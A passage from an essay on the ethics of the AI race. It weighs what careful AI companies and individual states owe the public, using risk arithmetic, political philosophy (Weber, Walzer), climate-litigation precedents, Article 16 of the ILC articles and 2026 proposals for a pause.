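Suppose Alexander is right that a careful company may continue. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a company then takes on further duties. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is not confident about whether people may build a technology that threatens everyone if their reason is that competitors would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

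People on either side of the dispute over SURA can accept this duty, which follows from the excuse itself. Someone who says "we have no choice, because others are racing" admits that the race is bad and that they would rather not be in it. If they then make no effort to end it, they give others a reason to doubt that the race is why they are building. Campaigners outside the companies have some duty to end it as well, but they don't impose the risk, and few of them have a chief executive's access to governments. Soares also asks whether it matters that the builders earn billions along the way. It seems to, in at least one respect. A company that profits from a race it says it regrets has a motive to let it continue, so outsiders need stronger evidence of its efforts to end the race.

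Doing "everything in their power" is probably too much to ask of a junior engineer, who has other obligations, but it is closer to a reasonable demand on the head of a leading AI company.

**Candour about the risk.** People can't help change circumstances that nobody has described to them. Soares complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. He said that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately. Soares is a committed opponent of the race and chose the example to make a point, and Amodei has written at length about the dangers of AI. But a long essay doesn't replace a plain answer on television, because far fewer people will read it.

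Evan Hubinger volunteered a blunter warning. Stanciuc quotes the post in which he agreed with Coxon the day after the resignation: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His frankness lets the public judge for themselves, though it doesn't justify his staying. Fortune notes that sceptics hear such warnings as advertising that makes the product seem all-powerful. Candour is more convincing when it harms the company, as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence surely does.

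**Stated exit conditions.** A company or an employee can state in advance what would make them stop. Such an exit condition is most useful if someone else can check whether it has been met. Amodei's promise to stop depends on what Anthropic believes, which nobody outside the company can check.

The fallback suggests a better condition. If the purpose of staying ahead is to have time for alignment research at the end, the company should be able to say roughly how much time it needs. If it says six months but its lead stays below one month for a year, as CA23 expects, it no longer has this reason to race and should find another or stop. Outsiders could track the lead using published test scores, at least for released models. The figure would be a guess, and the company would be tempted to lower it, but it would have to do so in public.

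Employees can set conditions for themselves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes it. He knew the arguments against going because he had led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. He set out his view of the company and his intentions before he started. A statement like this gives friends and critics something to hold the employee to later. A safety researcher might write, for example, that she will resign if the company twice releases a model against her team's advice. Officials in the effectiveness trap that Luban describes have set no such limit, which makes it harder for them to notice when they have gone too far.

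Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it, though he says he was speaking only for himself. This is normal practice, but it also shows that employees who want to be frank about their company usually have to consider how it will react.

**Support for binding limits.** In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith distinguishes three things that make advanced AI safer to develop: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how great the risk is, and what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Safety researchers at a company can contribute a lot to the first two. The third is mostly beyond them, because a company that restrains only itself may just change who is in the lead.

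Williams and Freund pointed out that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push for regulation. CA23 counts political influence among the benefits of Anthropic's commercial success, but this influence reduces risk only if the company uses it to support limits that would actually constrain AI development. Its support means most when the limits would also take away the company's lead. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would do that to every company at the frontier. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, perhaps because nobody could enforce it or because it would leave foreign developers untouched. It should then say which binding limit it would accept instead, and lobby for it as hard as it lobbies for anything else.

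## Should a state abstain when others will not?

If the United States banned work on frontier models, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do it there, and a replacement would have to come from another country, most likely China. But the officials who decide whether to impose a ban are also responsible for the safety of millions of people, who can't leave their country as easily as Coxon left Anthropic.

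### How abstaining could change total risk

Suppose two states are building powerful AI, and each project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the other. Total risk is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. If one state withdraws and the other carries on as before, total risk falls to 5 per cent.

Now suppose that only the first project to finish matters, perhaps because the first superintelligence would determine whether anyone builds another. If both projects carry a 5 per cent risk, total risk is 5 per cent whichever finishes first, and one state's withdrawal does not change it. But if the state that withdraws would have finished first, and its rival's project carries an 8 per cent risk, the withdrawal raises total risk from 5 to 8 per cent.

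Nobody knows which of these sketches best fits the United States and China. An American halt would also slow Chinese companies, so total risk might fall at first. But China could probably finish the work alone given enough years.

If abstaining would lower total risk, a state has the same reason to abstain as it has to prevent any other disaster. It is harder to say whether it has any reason to abstain when the danger would be just as great if it took no part.

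### Can a state do wrong?

In 2015 the British government redeemed the last of the bonds it had issued to pay for the First World War. The ministers who issued them were long dead, but few people thought this released their successors from the debt. We usually treat states as agents whose obligations outlast their officials. A sceptic could reply that the duty fell on the ministers of 2015, and that "Britain" is only a convenient name for a series of governments.

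As with companies, this dispute matters mainly for promises, since a treaty to pause AI would be worth little if it bound only the people who signed it.

States also give their members less choice than companies do. An engineer can resign and an investor can sell, but most citizens can't leave, and they have to pay taxes. The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, observes that a politician, unlike other ambitious people, claims to act "on our behalf, even in our name". He adds that politicians take risks for our greater good that endanger some of us.

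### Reasons that remain when total risk stays the same

An election arguably gives a government authority to impose some risks on its own citizens, for example by licensing a nuclear power station. That authority does not extend to endangering foreigners, who never consented, and about 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States.

A farmer in Kenya can have a claim against the United States that doesn't depend on what China would do, even though American restraint would make her no safer if China ran the same risk. If two of her neighbours each want to dump a load of rubbish in her field, and there is room for only one, each owes it to her not to, even if the other would dump his load instead.

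The weight of this claim depends on why the state is building. Like a replaceable company, it can't justify building by appealing to new medicines that would be developed anyway. It would mainly gain its own share of the money and power, which is a poor reason to endanger a Kenyan farmer. It has a better reason if it fears that a rival with powerful AI would dominate it. Abstaining could then make domination more likely without changing the risk of catastrophe, and the state would be relying on the counterweight version of the argument.

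**Making citizens party to a wrong.** A state that builds dangerous AI pays for some of it with taxes and protects the work by law, so citizens who object still help to support it. They bear little guilt for this. Kutz holds people accountable for what they intentionally take part in, and paying tax to stay out of prison is hardly intentional participation in an AI programme. The objection to the state's taking part is that the government uses these citizens for something they think is wrong.

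Governments routinely spend money on things some citizens think are wrong, though. Pacifists pay for armies, and a state that never did this could do very little. A halt would also go against some people's consciences, since a citizen who thinks it would leave her children at China's mercy would still have to obey the law imposing it. Making people contribute against their conscience can therefore make a wrong worse, but it doesn't make building wrong to begin with. At most, the objection supports smaller measures, such as protecting government scientists who refuse to take part.

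A state that abstains keeps its standing to demand restraint from others, whereas one that joins a race can hardly complain when others do the same. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. It could then argue for limits on nuclear weapons without hypocrisy, and in 1995 it helped persuade other countries to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

China's response to the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 partly tests this reason. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Qi (2026) reports in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts saw both the calls to slow down and the calls to continue as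 ways of containing China. That accusation would be harder to make against a country that had already stopped.

But standing might not have persuaded everyone. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports remarks by Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, he said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions adopted "simply because of one concern or another". If Gao means this, he would presumably say the same after an American halt. However, public statements are a weak guide to what China would accept in private negotiations.

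If a state's moral standing to object persuades others to abstain too, abstaining lowers total risk, so the state has an ordinary reason to abstain. If the state persuades nobody, it keeps only the right to complain, and its citizens can fairly ask why they should give up their advantage.

### Officials as trustees

George's family would have suffered some of the consequences if he had refused the weapons job, but a whole country suffers them when a president refuses to build a weapon. Critics can say that officials hold power in trust and have no right to keep their own consciences clear if their citizens will suffer for it.

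The sociologist Max Weber made a classic case for this view in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich shortly after the First World War. He distinguishes an "ethic of ultimate ends", in which people do what they think right and leave the results to God, from an "ethic of responsibility", in which they answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. The gospel forbids resisting evil with force, but Weber says that a politician has to do so, "or else you are responsible for the evil winning out". Williams denied that private people are responsible in this way for what others do, but Weber thought politicians took on that responsibility with the job. He advised anyone who wanted to save their soul not to seek salvation in politics. On this view, Bethe's reason for refusing, "to save my own soul", would be a better reason for a physicist than for a minister.

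Weber also says that a responsible politician has no right to assume that other people are good. A minister therefore can't defend a halt by describing how safe the world would be if every state joined it. The gospel tells a rich man to give away all he has, but Weber's politician thinks this senseless unless everybody does it, and so prefers a tax. On AI, the same politician would seek a treaty and keep building until there was one.

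Walzer agrees that we would not want leaders who always kept to their principles, but he denies that doing what the office requires leaves them innocent. To illustrate this problem of "dirty hands", he imagines a new leader who has always condemned torture and has come to power promising to end a colonial war. Bombs will go off in apartment buildings within a day, and a captured rebel probably knows where they are. The leader orders the rebel's torture. Walzer thinks the leader is right to give the order but is also guilty of a moral crime, which he ought to acknowledge and perhaps do penance for.

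Walzer suggests that politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, but that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might be forced to do terrible things. So a chemist may turn down a weapons post without having to show that refusing makes the world better, and a minister may resign. But a minister who stays has to consider how a halt would affect everyone else.

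Even so, a trustee can't do everything that would benefit the people he serves. Someone who manages an orphan's money may not steal to increase it, because the orphan has no right to other people's money. Officials likewise act for their citizens, who can't pass on a right they never had. Americans may not gamble with Kenyan lives to make themselves richer, so their government may not do so for them. But they may defend themselves, so their government may defend them. This limit therefore rules out building for profit or prestige more clearly than building for defence.

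The trustee's objection is also weaker than it looks when total risk stays the same. Under Weber's ethic, officials must answer for results, but the chance of catastrophe is the same whether they build or not. An official has to dirty his hands, in Walzer's sense, only if doing so achieves something. To justify building, the official must therefore show that it achieves some other result that is important enough, such as protection from a rival.

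Weber thought that responsibility had a limit. He was moved by the mature politician who feels responsible for the consequences and still reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He did not think anyone could derive that point from an ethical theory. He was also suspicious of people who use bad means one last time to make such means unnecessary. He recalled that German officers told their men before every offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. Someone who proposes to win the AI race to make AI safe makes the same kind of promise. It could be true, but it needs better evidence than the officers had.

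### When abstaining would raise total risk

If a halt would give the lead to a more reckless state, the safety of people who never consented becomes a reason to build. American restraint would put the Kenyan farmer in greater danger, and if asked, she would probably want the more careful country to continue. The standing a state gains by stopping is also worth less, since few would want to follow an example that left the world in more danger. Because the possible loss of life is so large, even a small increase in the chance of extinction would outweigh the remaining reasons to abstain, as it did for an individual with a threshold.

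But if necessity is a state's only justification for doing something dangerous, it may do no more of it than is necessary. It should go no faster than it must to stay ahead of the reckless rival, and it should keep offering to stop if the rival will. It could also share its safety methods with the rival, because a safer rival reduces the danger to everybody. A government that cites the rival to justify racing at full speed, and rejects every offer of a deal, is no longer acting out of necessity.

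Officials would also have to show that a halt would raise total risk. They have an interest in believing this, since building brings them power and money. They can also easily mistake a more dangerous *opponent* for a more dangerous *developer*. A government can be a military threat and still be careful with its own AI, if only because it doesn't want to lose control of it.

### Courts and the claim that others would do it anyway

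Governments and companies have used similar arguments to defend greenhouse gas emissions, and several courts have had to answer them.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate emissions from new cars. The agency argued that growing emissions from China, India and other developing countries would probably cancel out any American cut. The US Supreme Court considered this argument when deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, and rejected it by five votes to four. It said that an American cut would slow the rise in global emissions whatever happened elsewhere, and that agencies, like legislatures, "do not generally resolve massive problems" all at once. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought it pure conjecture that regulating new American cars would save any of the Massachusetts coast. The ruling on this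 point concerned what a cut could achieve and did not address blame.

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government for planning too small a cut in greenhouse gas emissions. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to reduce emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court ruled that the state could not excuse itself by pointing to its small share of global emissions or to other countries' failures, because every country could then escape its responsibility in the same way.

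In Glover's terms, the governments in both cases were arguing that "one country changes nothing", not that "someone else will do it". An American cut would not have caused the growth in China's emissions, which were growing for China's own reasons.

Gloucester Resources, an Australian mining company, made the replacement argument when it wanted to dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales and extract 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. Its expert witness said that if Australian mines did not supply steelmaking coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, so emissions would be at least as high. Lawyers call this the market substitution argument, and its critics call it the drug dealer's defence. According to the *Gloucester Resources case*, a summary on an Australian environmental law site, Australian courts and governments had accepted versions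 of the argument in numerous earlier cases.

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused permission for a coal mine and rejected the argument that other coal would replace its output if it were not built. He found that the company had not shown that anyone would open a replacement mine, and that developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines too. Replacement also depended on prices and demand, about which he had too little evidence. He cited a 2017 American appeal court ruling that had called the assumption of full replacement "irrational" because it contradicts the basic economics of supply and demand.

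Mines, like researchers, are usually only partly replaced. When a mine doesn't open, coal becomes slightly more expensive, so other mines dig more but customers also use less. If other mines made up 70 per cent of Rocky Hill's 21 million tonnes, the refusal would keep 6.3 million tonnes in the ground.

Preston also found what he called a logical flaw. If a mine's effect on the environment is unacceptable, it "does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might have the same effect. This rejects the moral premise only where the replacement is uncertain. He did not have to decide what to do about a certain one. He also said that the mine's effects on the landscape and the community were reason enough to refuse it, and that climate change was a further reason. The company decided not to appeal. Later that year, a state planning commission rejected the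 market substitution argument when it refused another large mine, at Bylong.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. The court concluded that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that an injured state can hold one state responsible for its breach without pursuing all the others. But a state owes reparation only if there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between its breach and the damage. A state therefore can't escape responsibility just because others also emitted, though the injured state may find it hard to prove what damage a particular emitter caused.

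### Why AI is not like emissions

The climate rulings rely heavily on the fact that emissions add up. Each tonne makes warming slightly worse, so a Dutch cut does some good even if China emits more. The rulings are much less helpful if one AI system would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Imagine that five countries each have an AI project, and that each project has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If one country withdraws and the rest carry on as before, total risk falls by:

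*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

If one state withdraws, total risk falls by the probability that its project, and no other, would have caused a catastrophe. That reduction is about 1.8 percentage points if *p* is 2 per cent, and about eight points if *p* is 20 per cent. If *p* is 90 per cent, it is less than a hundredth of a point, because one of the other four projects would almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway.

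So the courts' reasoning applies fairly well to AI projects that are each unlikely to go wrong, but hardly at all to projects that are almost sure to go wrong. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone have the most reason to want a worldwide halt, but they should expect the least from one country withdrawing, unless it influences others. One country's withdrawal would also achieve nothing if only the first project mattered and the others were just as dangerous.

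The Dutch judges' other argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on adding anything up. If each state may excuse itself by pointing to the others, no state is responsible for a catastrophe they could have prevented.

### Helping another state: Article 16

States can also contribute to a danger by supplying the means for it. Tony Blair, quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, defended British arms exports by saying that another country would otherwise supply the same arms. A rule of international law covers some of these cases. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding another state's breach of international law if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the aiding state committed it.

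The Commission explains in its commentary that the aid need only have contributed significantly, even if it wasn't essential. Suppose one state sells ingredients for nerve agents to another, knowing that the buyer will make banned weapons with them. The seller can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a third state was ready to sell the same ingredients. This is close to Lepora and Goodin's view that being replaceable doesn't end complicity.

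But the Commission does give some weight to what would have happened anyway. If the other state would clearly have committed the wrong without the help, the helper does not have to pay compensation for the wrong itself, though it is still responsible for having helped. The law thus separates whether a state did wrong from how much it owes. People who say "someone else would have done it" often confuse the two.

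Article 16 barely applies to the AI race itself, because the United States and China are competing rather than helping each other, and no treaty makes it unlawful to build a superintelligence. It might apply if a state sold advanced chips to a government it knew would use them for something already unlawful, such as an illegal attack. If a treaty limited AI, knowingly helping another state break it could also be wrongful under Article 16.

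### Pause, negotiate and perhaps resume

The AI Futures Project has proposed a sequence for the United States that doesn't require anyone to know in advance how China will react. Lifland describes it in his response to Amodei:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
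3. If the negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. Meanwhile, use other means to slow China down.

If Lifland is right that safety will take many years, racing carefully is not an adequate substitute for a deal, because the American lead is much shorter than that.

The AI Futures Project described the deal it wants in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would slowly increase the power of their systems.

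Like Irving's proposal for companies, the sequence tests whether restraint changes anything and limits the loss if it doesn't. But long negotiations could use up the American lead, so a rival that wanted to win would have a reason to prolong them while it caught up.

It is also unclear how anyone would establish that China was determined to race "come what may". American officials would make that judgement, and some of them would be impatient to restart. Groves went on treating a German bomb as possible long after the British had stopped believing in it. The plan would be harder to abuse if the government said before the talks what would count as failure, such as China refusing to allow inspections of its largest data centres by a given date.

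The US government has so far rejected a pause. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate, and that this would be "a threat to every single American". This is the trustee's argument that stopping first would be irresponsible because American citizens would suffer for it. But Johnson assumed that a halt would make them less safe, without comparing the danger of losing to China with the danger of the race itself.

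Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that President Trump called warnings about AI exaggerated, said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. This is the better-hands version of the argument applied to a country. It works for dangers that depend on who controls AI, such as a hostile government using it for cyberattacks, but not for a system that nobody can control, because the country that built it would not have won anything.

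David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman that he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's position. If a slower American industry would lose the race to China, it would lose whether the companies slowed down voluntarily or by law. A law would at least stop each company from worrying that the others would carry on.

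Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called in December for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she presented the pause as a matter of national security and also wants to stop selling powerful chips to China. The chip ban would make it harder for China to take the lead during the pause, which partly answers Johnson. But it would also give Chinese officials a reason to see the pause as another attempt to contain them, which might make them less willing to agree to their own.
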